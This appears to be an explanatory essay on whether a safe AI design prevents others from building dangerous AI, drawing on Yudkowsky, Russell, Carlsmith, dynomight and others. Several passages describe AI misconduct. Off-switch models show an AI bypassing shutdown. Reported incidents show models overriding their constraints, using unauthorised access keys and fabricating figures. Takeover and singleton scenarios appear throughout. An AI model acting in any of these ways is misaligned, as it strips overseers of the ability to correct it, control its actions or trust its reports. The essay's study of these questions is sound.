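# Does designing beneficial AI prevent dangerous AI from being built?

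## Two aims: making an AI safe and making sure no one builds an unsafe one

Beneficial AI is artificial intelligence designed to serve human interests. Writers mostly use the older name, friendly AI, for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Research on building beneficial AI overlaps with alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A different aim is to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, which is AI able to cause irreparable harm on a global scale by pursuing its own goals or those of the people running it.

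One team can achieve the first aim by building a safe AI, but the second depends on what every builder does, everywhere, for as long as the danger lasts. A single dangerous AI would mean the second aim had failed, even if a safe one already existed.

Making one AI safe can do little to prevent a dangerous one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hundred teams can build advanced AI, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of producing a dangerous one. If those chances are independent, the probability of getting through twenty years without a dangerous AI is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 13.5 percent. Making one team perfectly safe raises that to about 13.8 percent, while halving the risk at all hundred raises it to about 37 percent. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. A powerful safe AI might change what the other ninety-nine teams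 can do, and much of the disagreement on this subject is about whether it would. Without such an effect, a safe design helps prevention mainly if other builders adopt it.

### Research on beneficial AI

The idea of friendly AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applied the term to AI systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans without harming them. He held that the AI's goals themselves had to be right, and he ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would fail once the AI improved itself. He also saw that this would not stop other builders from making a dangerous AI. He compared every project launching its own independent AI to flipping through a deck of cards, where "sooner or later you'll turn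 up the ace of spades", and wrote that a long run of good AIs would be followed by an aggressor.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and a machine optimises it, is a mistake because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. He wants machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this idea as an assistance game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, the human's, but only the human knows at the start what it is, so good play includes teaching by the human and learning by the robot.

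The best-known result concerns the off switch. A machine with a fixed objective generally has a reason to disable its switch, since it achieves nothing once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with three options: act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to press the switch. The robot does not know the action's value to the human, U, and being switched off counts as zero. Acting at once is worth the average of U. Waiting for a rational human, who blocks the action exactly when U is negative, is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which is never less. If the robot believes the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5, so the robot gains 3 by leaving its switch alone.

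The gain shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain about U, and it can turn negative if the human chooses badly. With a human who presses the switch at random half the time, waiting in the same example is worth only 1, and the robot does better to act. (The paper's own illustration is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red button.)

Even a rational human may lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant deciding whether to run code that deletes files. The human knows which version of the operating system is installed, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. In the paper's example, an assistant that always asks first gets an average payoff of 1. An assistant that asks only about code for the newer version, and runs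 code for the older one without asking, gets 1.75. The best policy for both parties therefore has the machine sometimes bypass the off switch. Giving the human more information does not reliably fix this, and sometimes makes the machine defer less. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, in which the human sends a shutdown command along with her preferences. It looks for a machine that neither blocks its own shutdown nor causes it.

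These results all hold for a machine that someone has chosen to build this way, and Russell himself has doubts about enforcing that choice.

No such theorems have been proved about the AI systems of late 2026. Developers train them, test them and monitor them in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so the company relies on proxies: fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

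The known failures are ordinary. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes six cases that OpenAI published in September 2026. An unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. Another model, asked for earnings figures, used exposed access keys without permission and made the figures up when that failed. OpenAI warned against treating the six cases as a measure of how often such failures happen. It also said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior*). METR, an independent evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models, was somewhat calmer. It questioned the methods but agreed that the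 risk was low, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

So the first aim, making an AI safe, is still some way off. Whether achieving it would also ensure that no one builds an unsafe AI is a separate question, which we can consider now by assuming the technical problem is solved.

### Local and global solutions

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) distinguish between local and global solutions in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. A local solution makes one AI system safe, for example through alignment or "boxing" (confining an AI so that it cannot act freely on the world). A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They observe that most proposals in the field are local. A local solution can become global either through external means, such as an international agreement that everyone use it, or because the first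 AI built on it becomes the only global power.

They sort global solutions by how many advanced AIs the world ends up with, which gives four groups.

In the "no AI" group, people ban advanced AI or otherwise keep it from being made. A world authority might restrict something scarce that builders need. The paper's best candidate is chip factories, of which there were around 200 by its count. The "one AI" group relies on a first-mover effect, in which the first AI to pass some capability threshold decides what happens afterwards. That AI might serve as a guardian AI, a safe AI whose task is to stop others from building or using dangerous AI. It might also become, or make its owners, a singleton, which is a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to itself.

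The third group is a net of AIs that police each other. Together they would be more intelligent than any single rogue AI, and their differing goals would protect against a mistake in any one design. Turchin and colleagues leave open whether such a net would be stable or would collapse into war or the rule of one AI. In the last group, "humans inside AI", people become part of the advanced systems through brain implants, copies of human minds running on computers, or organisations that combine people and software. But a more powerful AI might arise inside the arrangement and no longer need the humans, so this approach needs policing as well.

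They prefer local solutions that scale up safely, such as a wide range of narrow AI services, or cheap ready-made AI "brains" with limited abilities and built-in safety measures. To scale up these services and brains, as well as models of human minds, they add an AI police force that keeps rogue AIs from appearing. This policing extends the protection worldwide, and safe design makes the AI that does it trustworthy.

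The paper rejects "no AI" as unethical, because it would forgo AI's benefits, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is so strong. These objections are weaker against narrower development controls, which are laws, monitoring and enforcement that stop people from building dangerous AI. Such controls, for example limits on training or the tracking of chips, could leave most AI unrestricted. They don't clearly fit into a classification based on the number of AIs.

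The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly concludes that one actor's success at alignment would be "very much not enough" to avoid a later loss of control. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025) counts the problem as solved when someone has built superintelligent agents and can safely get their main benefits, and no loss of control to AIs has occurred. Even then, a rogue AI may already be loose, the careful actor may hold too small a share of the world's power, or its safety methods may be too slow for a race that is still going on. Carlsmith still thinks the achievement would matter a great deal, partly because the successful actor could ask its superintelligent AI to help with other actors' alignment problems.

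### Who might build a dangerous AI

Four kinds of builder might pass over a safe design that already exists, and better research does not reach them equally.

Careless builders give safety too little attention, though they don't oppose it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026, complaining that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Research can reach careless builders if it gives them something they can use. Turchin and colleagues suggest selling safety as a service, with training and customer support, which they expect to spread more widely than a published PDF. But Robinson blamed a failure of culture, which a better tool may not fix.

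The hurried competitor accepts the danger and fears that a rival will get there first. This builder cares about the alignment tax, which is the capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safe. Yudkowsky expected the tax to be small, with at most a tenth as many programmer-hours going into friendliness as into the rest of the AI. He made an exception for a world with a great surplus of computing power, where brute-force methods such as simulated evolution would work well, friendliness would take up most of the effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. Carlsmith points out that the tax need not fall to zero, as long as it is low enough for the competition that actually exists.

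A company can accept that AI is dangerous and still speed up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while the company's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. This is evidence of haste, but it doesn't show that the company skipped any particular safety step.

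Some builders don't believe the danger is real, so they see no reason to give up even a little for safety. They won't adopt a safe design unless it is also cheaper or works better. Better evidence of the risks might persuade them to be careful, because nearly every actor has a selfish reason to keep control of its own AI, as Carlsmith notes. For these builders, research that demonstrates failures is probably worth more than research that fixes them.

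A malicious builder wants to cause harm, or wants power and does not mind causing harm. Carlsmith gives the example of a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. This AI would be dangerous but would not have "gone rogue" in his sense, because it would be doing what its makers intended. Better alignment research would not stop the cult, and it may well help a would-be dictator, who needs his AI to obey him and would adopt any technique that made it do so. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer of the alignment tools they propose selling could align an AI with "a dangerous, egoistic goal".

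Prevention therefore needs something besides a good design, at least for malicious builders and for any others whom research fails to reach. How much more it needs depends on four questions:

- Can safe AIs stop unsafe ones?
- Will developers adopt safe designs without being made to?
- How fast does the ability to build dangerous AI spread, as compute (the computing power used to train or run an AI) gets cheaper and developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify?
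- Can anyone find and stop illicit development, meaning the building or training of AI in breach of a law or agreement meant to keep dangerous AI from being made?

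## The case that a safe design is not enough

Russell believes that a safe design is possible, so his doubts about what it would achieve carry some weight. Near the end of *If We Succeed*, he supposes that researchers have overcome every technical obstacle to building superintelligent AI that provably benefits people. He asks whether we would then be "home free" and answers, "Not necessarily." People would still have to agree on the right design principles, and someone would have to prevent the deployment of AI built any other way.

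He is fairly hopeful about agreement. Researchers would need to settle on templates for safe design so that lawmakers have something concrete to require. Industry would then have a reason to accept strict standards early, because one company's failure would damage every company in the field. He points to mobile phone apps as a small precedent, since they already have to meet standards that a machine can check.

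Russell is "less sanguine" about enforcement. In his example, a Dr. Evil who wants to take over the world might "remove the safety catch" and deploy a badly designed AI that destroys the world instead. Russell calls this a hugely magnified version of the malware problem, and he sees no grounds for optimism in the record on malware. In the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune*, society bans all intelligent machines. He hopes that if institutions ever find a solution to malware, a less drastic measure would be enough for AI.

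Dangerous AI is easier to police than malware in one respect. Anyone can write malicious code on an ordinary laptop, whereas training an advanced AI has so far taken large numbers of scarce chips, which enforcers can monitor. But enforcement would have to work much better against AI that can do irreparable harm, because the world has put up with malware only by being able to recover from the attacks.

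### The second system problem

In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines two builders. One is smart and careful, and makes an AI that would never hurt anyone or build another AI that could. The other, who is "dumb and sloppy", sees how good it is and makes one too, and everyone dies. Neither builder is malicious, and the careful one makes no technical mistake. Malicious builders would make things worse. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that once a recipe for a rogue AI is generally accessible, it takes only one or a few genocidal people to build one.

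The argument has five premises, and each of the main rival views denies one of them:

1. After someone has built a safe AI, other people can still build powerful AIs of their own. (Those who expect the first safe AI to stop its rivals deny this.)
2. Some of those people will not use the safe design. (Those who expect the design to be so cheap or so useful that everyone adopts it deny this.)
3. An AI built without the safe design has a real chance of being dangerous. (Those who think that AI is safe by default, or will never become powerful enough to matter, deny this.)
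4. Other AIs will not reliably stop a dangerous one. (Those who trust a large population of safe AIs to police the rest deny this.)
5. Society cannot withstand what a dangerous AI would do. (Those who want to make society more resilient deny this, or think that people can make it false.)

It follows that a safe design does not prevent catastrophe unless people also find a way to keep others from building dangerous AI. Supporters of development controls accept all five premises, but the argument doesn't show that controls would work. Dynomight lists regulation, secrecy, hardware limits and worldwide surveillance as possible controls, and suspects that blocking unsafe AI may be harder than alignment. One reader commented on the post that restrictions would mostly bind ethical builders and leave AI development to underground ones. If so, controls could raise the share of projects that are unsafe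 even while reducing the total number of projects.

The premise that others will want to build advanced AI is the easiest to support. Russell calculates that AI that could give everyone on Earth a respectable living standard by American measures would raise world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra income is worth $13.5 quadrillion today. That is a reason to build advanced AI, but not to build it unsafely, so it doesn't support the premise about adoption.

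Dynomight's most original point is that several common methods of making an AI safe would make it bad at guarding against dangerous AIs, even though a guardian AI is the obvious solution. An AI without limits would outwit one with deliberately limited abilities, and an AI that pursues goals independently would beat one that only follows orders. An AI that only answers questions couldn't beat an independent one even at the computer game StarCraft. A boxed AI, which is cut off from the outside world, couldn't stop a rival from stealing nuclear launch codes.

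Even a guardian with full control of the world's weapons would be at a disadvantage if its safety measures made it slower or less intelligent than an AI without them. Dynomight therefore thinks the guardian's makers must tell it to stop anyone else from building AI, hope for a lead that nobody can close, or hope that the alignment tax (the performance lost to safety measures) is zero. A guardian with far more chips than its challengers could tolerate some tax, but its safety would then depend on keeping others from getting those chips.

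Dynomight also considers limiting the damage, and compares AI with nuclear weapons. The largest warhead in the American stockpile would cause heavy damage within about 3 kilometres. At the average population density of the continental United States, that circle would hold about 1,213 people. Manhattan is some 670 times as dense, so abandoning large cities would in principle make any single bomb survivable. Dynomight expects this to work less well against AI, because an intelligent adversary would adapt. If people split into isolated groups to stop a virus from spreading, the AI could make a virus that birds carry.

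### How the risk adds up

A fast takeoff is a rapid jump in an AI's abilities to far beyond the human level. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Dewey (2015) argues that if each AI project carries some risk that a fast takeoff ends in catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially as projects multiply, until something ends the period of risk.

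If the risk is a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 69 years. Halving the risk extends this to about 138 years but doesn't end the danger. The chance of survival levels off above zero only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking fast enough. For example, a risk that starts at 10 percent and halves every year leaves about an 81 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A safe design could therefore be enough if its use spread until the remaining risk fell to almost nothing.

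Dewey does not count on this, because many projects may be unable or unwilling to make the investment that robust control requires. He finds four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the risk period: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on the world by its own decisions, a project that uses AI to gain the power it needs, and some other decisive technological advantage. A safe design that anyone may use or ignore is not among them. His slides for an earlier talk, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014), list safety engineering and regulation as separate options. He thought then that a complete solution was probably too hard to plan, and that it was better to help future people become well informed, coordinated and technically prepared.

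A simple formula helps to show how the premises interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose N projects build advanced AI in a year, and a share a of them use a safe design that never fails. Each of the others has a probability p of producing an AI that will cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it. Other AIs, people and institutions stop such an AI with probability d. If the projects are independent of one another, the probability of surviving the year is:

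survival = (1 − p(1 − d))^(N(1 − a))

Suppose 95 percent of 200 projects use the safe design, and each of the other ten has a 10 percent chance (p) of producing a dangerous AI. If nobody can stop a dangerous AI, the probability of survival is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 percent. If defenders stop nine dangerous AIs out of ten, the risk from each unsafe project falls to 1 percent, and the probability of survival rises to about 90 percent. Over ten such years, it falls to about 37 percent.

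| Share using the safe design | Chance of stopping a dangerous AI | Survival, one year | Survival, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the number of unsafe projects from ten to one helps almost exactly as much as cutting the share of dangerous AIs that get past defences to a tenth. On these numbers, neither adoption of the safe design nor defence has to be perfect, but a decent chance of surviving ten years requires a very high level of one or a high level of both. The safe design still matters, because if none of the 200 projects used it and nobody could stop a dangerous AI, the formula puts the chance of surviving even one year at less than one in a billion.

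These figures depend on the independence assumption, which is probably too pessimistic. Builders share methods and published research, so their unsafe AIs may well turn out dangerous together or harmless together. Suppose p is equally likely to be 20 percent or zero. The average is still 10 percent, but the chance of surviving the first year with no defence rises from 35 percent to 55 percent, and it never drops below 50 percent in later years. In the extreme case, where either all unsafe projects cause a catastrophe or none does, ten of them are no more dangerous than one.

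Other links between projects make things worse. If a dangerous design leaks and others copy it, p goes up for everyone who builds later, though a frightening accident might lower it. The careful projects are also linked, because they share a design. If that design has a 5 percent chance of containing an unnoticed fatal flaw, the 90 percent chance of surviving one year falls to about 86 percent.

The formula also counts everyone with an aligned AI as harmless, so it omits the risk from a would-be dictator whose AI obeys him. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that if an artificial general intelligence (AGI) were powerful enough to dominate humanity, anyone with access to an aligned one could try to use it to do so.

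### Yudkowsky's balances of power

Defenders' chances of stopping a dangerous AI depend partly on the relative strength of safe and unsafe AIs. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, classifies strategies by how much cooperation they require. A local strategy requires one concentrated effort with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy requires most members of a large group, such as a country's voters, to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a few people defect, and Yudkowsky considers it unworkable.

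In the easiest case, Yudkowsky assumes that the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, and that a single friendly AI, together with human institutions, can fend off any number of unfriendly ones. One success is then enough, so a local strategy works and the second builder in dynomight's story does no lasting harm.

A majoritarian strategy fits a world in which the first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, but most AIs must be friendly to protect humanity from a few unfriendly ones. Yudkowsky compares this to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do damage, but not on a global scale. Most researchers would not want to build an unfriendly AI, so they would learn from one another's successes. Legislation could require them to report their safety strategies publicly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. These laws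 would not prevent every mistake, but humanity would still be protected if most AIs were friendly.

In the worst case, a single AI can destroy humanity despite everything friendly AIs do to protect it, and no AI is powerful enough to stop human researchers from building one AI after another. Humanity would then be safe only if no researcher ever built a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky concludes that in this case "we are doomed", though he thinks this combination of abilities is unlikely.

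Dynomight's worry about unsafe AI "anywhere, forever" depends on both of these assumptions. Even if attack is far easier than defence, a friendly AI could protect humanity by preventing anyone from building the attacker. Yudkowsky relied on a similar idea, because he expected a sharp jump in intelligence to produce a first-mover effect. But he argued that AIs that deliberately stop improving at a fixed level make no difference to the outcome, no matter how many of them people build, unless they can defeat or prevent AIs without that limit.

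He also held that whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe is a fact about possible AI designs, which people cannot change any more than they can change the speed of light. That seems too strong, because although the power of an AI design may be a fact of nature, the damage it can do also depends on what people have built to withstand it, as the example of the cities shows.

The majority case exposes a limit of the survival formula, which treats adoption and defence as separate quantities. If safe AIs do the defending, a fall in adoption both adds unsafe projects and weakens the defence against each of them. People may also be assuming the majority case without having argued for it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, criticises the many people who take comfort in AIs that misbehave only about 1 percent of the time. That comfort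 makes sense only if a few rogue AIs don't matter much, and the writer has never seen a satisfactory argument that they don't.

### Alignment as one route to survival

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), put alignment alongside the alternatives. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI for the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
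- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some AIs do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The paper treats a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight as layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent destruction. It estimates the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier layers have failed. The result is 6.25 percent if every layer has a 50 percent chance of working, and about 66 percent if every layer has a 10 percent chance. An "alignment fan" in the paper gives alignment a 50 percent chance, oversight 40, a ban 20 and a technical plateau 10, which makes destruction about 22 percent likely. With 90 percent confidence in alignment, the figure would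 be about 4 percent.

In this model, alignment is a claim about extremely powerful AIs in general, whoever builds them, over thousands of years. This complicates what looks like a strong case for putting nearly all effort into alignment. Even AIs that were indifferent to humanity would count as aligned, as long as they had no reason to destroy it. One team's working design would make alignment in this sense more likely, but someone who is 90 percent confident in it has to be confident both that safe designs can be built and that they will be widely adopted.

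Cappelen and colleagues also give a reason why success might not last. They imagine AIs that are indifferent to people and leave the Earth without harming anyone. AI labs would gain nothing from these AIs, so they would go back to building ones they could exploit. Perfectly controlled AIs would not be a stable end point either. As long as they caused no trouble, researchers would keep making them more powerful, and giving up a little control might make them much more powerful. So the same careful lab that built a safe system could later build a dangerous one.

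People who make this case point out that developers already had AI with practically no chance of doing serious harm, and still built stronger systems. This shows that developers aren't satisfied with safe products, but not that they would knowingly give up control when the stakes were catastrophic. Replacing a harmless system with a stronger one is also not a mistake if the new system is harmless too.

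Small risks also accumulate in Cappelen and colleagues' account of oversight, as they do in Dewey's argument. Most safety techniques depend at some point on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. Better AI may help make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect that new abilities will sometimes arrive before the means to control them. Over thousands of years, even brief periods without that control could add up to a high probability of destruction.

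The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four stories leave out a world of many superintelligent AIs in which the aligned ones restrain the others. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and offer a simple model to support it. Suppose each AI has the same chance of being aligned. If there is only one AI, everything depends on whether it is aligned. If there are many, the proportion that are aligned will roughly match that chance, and the aligned AIs could bargain for a similar share of resources and for humanity's survival. Anyone who dislikes risk should therefore prefer many AIs, since they would rather have a certain share than a chance of getting everything or nothing.

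They doubt things would go so smoothly. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, and misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. Aligned AIs might also be weaker because aligning them reduces their capabilities, a loss known as an alignment tax. Dung adds that if the list omits any survival story, the calculated probability of destruction is too high. Cappelen and colleagues agree their figures are upper bounds but doubt the overestimate is large.

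### When every AI is aligned

All these arguments concern builders who don't use a safe design, or who weaken it. Gerrit Großmann's argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) would apply even if everyone used one. He argues that alignment is normally a property of a single AI system, but harm can come from the way many systems interact with each other and with society. He also doubts that anyone can define alignment clearly or guarantee it.

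One of his examples is predictive policing. Software sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime there, and the software uses those observations to send still more police. This feedback loop can run out of control even if the police keep accurate records wherever they go. He also describes a small hacking group that would normally give up on an unfamiliar target. An aligned AI explains the target's architecture, interprets its logs and helps adapt existing code. Each answer is acceptable on its own, but together they make the break-in feasible.

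Großmann cites some experimental evidence. Shen and colleagues compared single AIs with organisations of several AIs, using models trained to follow the same written principles. The organisations achieved business goals better but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues found that private communication could lead AI agents with a shared cooperative objective to pursue conflicting goals. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned initially. The studies are evidence that today's safety training does not reliably carry over to groups, which is a weaker result than his claim about alignment in general.

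Russell describes a slower harm that also needs no rogue AI. People might let machines run their whole civilisation and lose the ability to run it themselves. Well-designed machines might limit their own help, but exertion is tiring, and people may choose machines that help a little more.

Most of these harms are not irreparable or global, so they don't make the AIs involved dangerous in the sense used in this debate. Großmann anticipates this objection and replies that it depends on people being able to identify catastrophic risks in advance, when small changes in a complex society can grow and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw. His reply is a good reason to keep watching, but it doesn't show how likely such a catastrophe is.

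The remedies also differ. A perfectly enforced rule that every AI must use the safe design would stop Russell's Dr. Evil and dynomight's sloppy builder, but it would do little about Großmann's feedback loops. For those, he recommends continuously monitoring AI's effects on society and preparing developers and institutions to respond together when something goes wrong.

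## The case that the first safe AI can secure the rest

A powerful safe AI could stop other builders from making a dangerous one, which a merely harmless AI would not do. If the first AI to reach some level of power can keep any dangerous one from following, only its builders have to get safety right. Building beneficial AI would then be enough to prevent dangerous AI, even if other builders were careless.

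### Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2008

Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect. It assumes that the first AI to cross a key threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and that if it is friendly, it can stop a hostile AI from coming into existence or harming people, or find some other way to ensure humanity's survival. A critical blog post, *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, quotes both assumptions.

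He described three ways this could happen. In the first, an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, and there are so few projects that no other AI reaches the same point before the first is too powerful to oppose. In the second, two AIs are nearly level, but one solves protein folding three days before the other and gets molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) six hours before it. That lead is long enough to disable the rival's research. In the third, the first AI to absorb the internet keeps other AIs out of it, then uses money, blackmail or persuasion to hold back other projects.

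The protein example shows that a lead of hours could be enough if the leader's power grows fast enough in that time. The example is now dated, because DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 and no one gained control of the world as a result. But Yudkowsky was imagining a superintelligence that could exploit the discovery within days, so AlphaFold only shows that solving protein folding is not decisive by itself.

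Yudkowsky then argued that raising a hundred million dollars for a research project is hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. A political movement needs decades of work and some luck, and its chances look better than they are because history books leave out the many movements that failed. In his classification, slowing down a dangerous technology requires the cooperation of a majority, and giving it up altogether tends to require unanimous cooperation, whereas a single project could build a friendly AI by itself. But that project would face a much harder technical problem, because it has to succeed on its first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

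He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely but not certain, and argued that it was safer to prepare for them. If no jump came, the project could switch to helping make most AIs friendly, and its technical work would still be useful. People who had planned for slow progress might have no second chance if a jump did come. But this comparison leaves out the political risk that a project openly trying to build the decisive AI first may push others to race it, which could leave the world worse off even if progress turned out to be slow.

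### From building it first to stopping everyone

Yudkowsky no longer recommends this plan. He and two co-founders set up the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, according to MIRI's own history. MIRI soon turned to technical research on making such AI safe, which remained its main work until about 2022. Since then it has mostly warned about the race to superintelligence, as MIRI (2025) explained in a fundraising appeal.

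In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website answers no to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They argue that present methods don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend, and that learning how to would normally take a lot of trial and error, which isn't possible with superintelligence. The Chernobyl reactor exploded even though it was well understood and its operators had careful safety manuals. AI engineers have nothing comparable, so it makes no difference whether good or bad people win the race. They recommend stopping instead, which they say "might not even be all that hard".

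Yudkowsky therefore still assumes that an unfriendly first mover would kill everyone, but has given up hope that today's developers can build a friendly one. This doesn't settle what a friendly one could do. His view of politics also seems to have changed, since in 2008 he thought that halting a technology usually required an impossible degree of agreement. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sees less of a reversal. In a comment on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he reads Yudkowsky as now believing that people can at best gain some time, perhaps a decade or two, and will then need another plan.

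### Four jobs for the first AI

Proposals differ in what they ask of the first AI, and so in how much its makers have to get right.

The most ambitious option is a sovereign AI, which acts on the world by its own decisions. To become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, which nobody can challenge, it needs a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff* (Sotala, 2016) quotes his definition of this as enough technological and other superiority to achieve "complete world domination". The AI might not need an army for this. Turchin and colleagues cite the physicist Max Tegmark's scenario of an AI that earns a fortune and then rigs elections or stages coups. They also suggest a gentler scenario, in which the AI is so good at finding agreements that everyone wants it as a negotiator. Nobody could correct a sovereign AI afterwards, so its makers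 would have to give it the right goals for everything it might ever decide.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a less powerful AI. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he asked whether an "AI nanny" might be humanity's best path forward. His follow-up, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), describes an AI with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers that would prevent the creation of dramatically superhuman AI, either permanently or until people understood how to create it safely. Its proposed features, according to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, include reinterpreting its goals when people ask it to, blocking any technology that would hinder it, and handing over control to another AI at a fixed time.

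These features are hard to combine. An AI that blocks whatever would hinder it has to make an exception for the people who correct it and for its successor. According to the same entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of friendly AI. If they are right, the nanny's limits save its makers little work. The limits might still reduce the damage from a mistake, because people would have a better chance of shutting down a mildly superhuman AI than a superintelligence.

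A pivotal act is a single action that stops other AI projects or delays them for a long time. One participant in discussions at MIRI recalls the example of melting all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. This person suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, and was told that the act had to be much bigger. Another commenter on Wei Dai's post recalls that around 2016 MIRI switched its goal from a sovereign AI to a minimal one, with just enough skill in science and engineering to stabilise the world. A team, probably of human minds copied into computers, would then solve the full problem.

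The makers of such an AI would only have to align it for one task. But the effect of a pivotal act can wear off. If the factories survived, manufacturers could replace the melted chips within years, so someone would have to repeat the act or use the time to find a lasting solution.

Dewey uses the term "AI-empowered project" for one in which people keep making the decisions and use AI to gain the power they need. Turchin and colleagues give a reason to hope that the first such project would be careful. Scientists on the Manhattan Project studied whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Later nuclear programmes were less careful. The Soviets exploded a bomb over their own troops, and the Indians dropped explosives for their first bomb while assembling it.

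Three programmes are weak evidence, and two physicists died at Los Alamos itself after accidents with a plutonium core in 1945 and 1946. The history of the bomb also counts against the first-mover argument. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and it did not use that lead to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. A decisive AI might give its owners far more power than a few dozen atomic bombs gave the United States, but they would have to be willing to use it.

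### Whether a safe AI would be strong enough

Dynomight objected that a guardian AI limited for safety would lose to an AI without limits. This assumes that the guardian has to fight a finished AI. If its job is instead to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, the first of dynomight's three ways out, its opponents are people with chips and electricity. A mildly superhuman guardian might well be able to find and shut down their data centres. Even an AI that only answers questions could help by telling inspectors where to look.

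This works only if the guardian catches every project early. An AI that it missed could become more capable than the guardian, whose abilities are fixed. The makers could let the guardian improve too, but they would then give up the limit that made them trust it. Dynomight writes that the guardian should stop others "by whatever means necessary", so a guardian that misjudged which projects were dangerous could do enormous harm while following its orders. One reader of the post suspects that forbidding rivals is the unstated plan of every major AI lab, but offers no evidence.

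Another of dynomight's ways out is to hope that making an AI safe doesn't make it less capable. This is a weak basis for a plan, because the guardian would face new challengers for as long as it existed, and no unsafe design could ever be allowed to outperform it. The remaining way out is to rely on a permanent lead, which requires the guardian's makers to get far enough ahead in the first place.

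### How big a lead is enough

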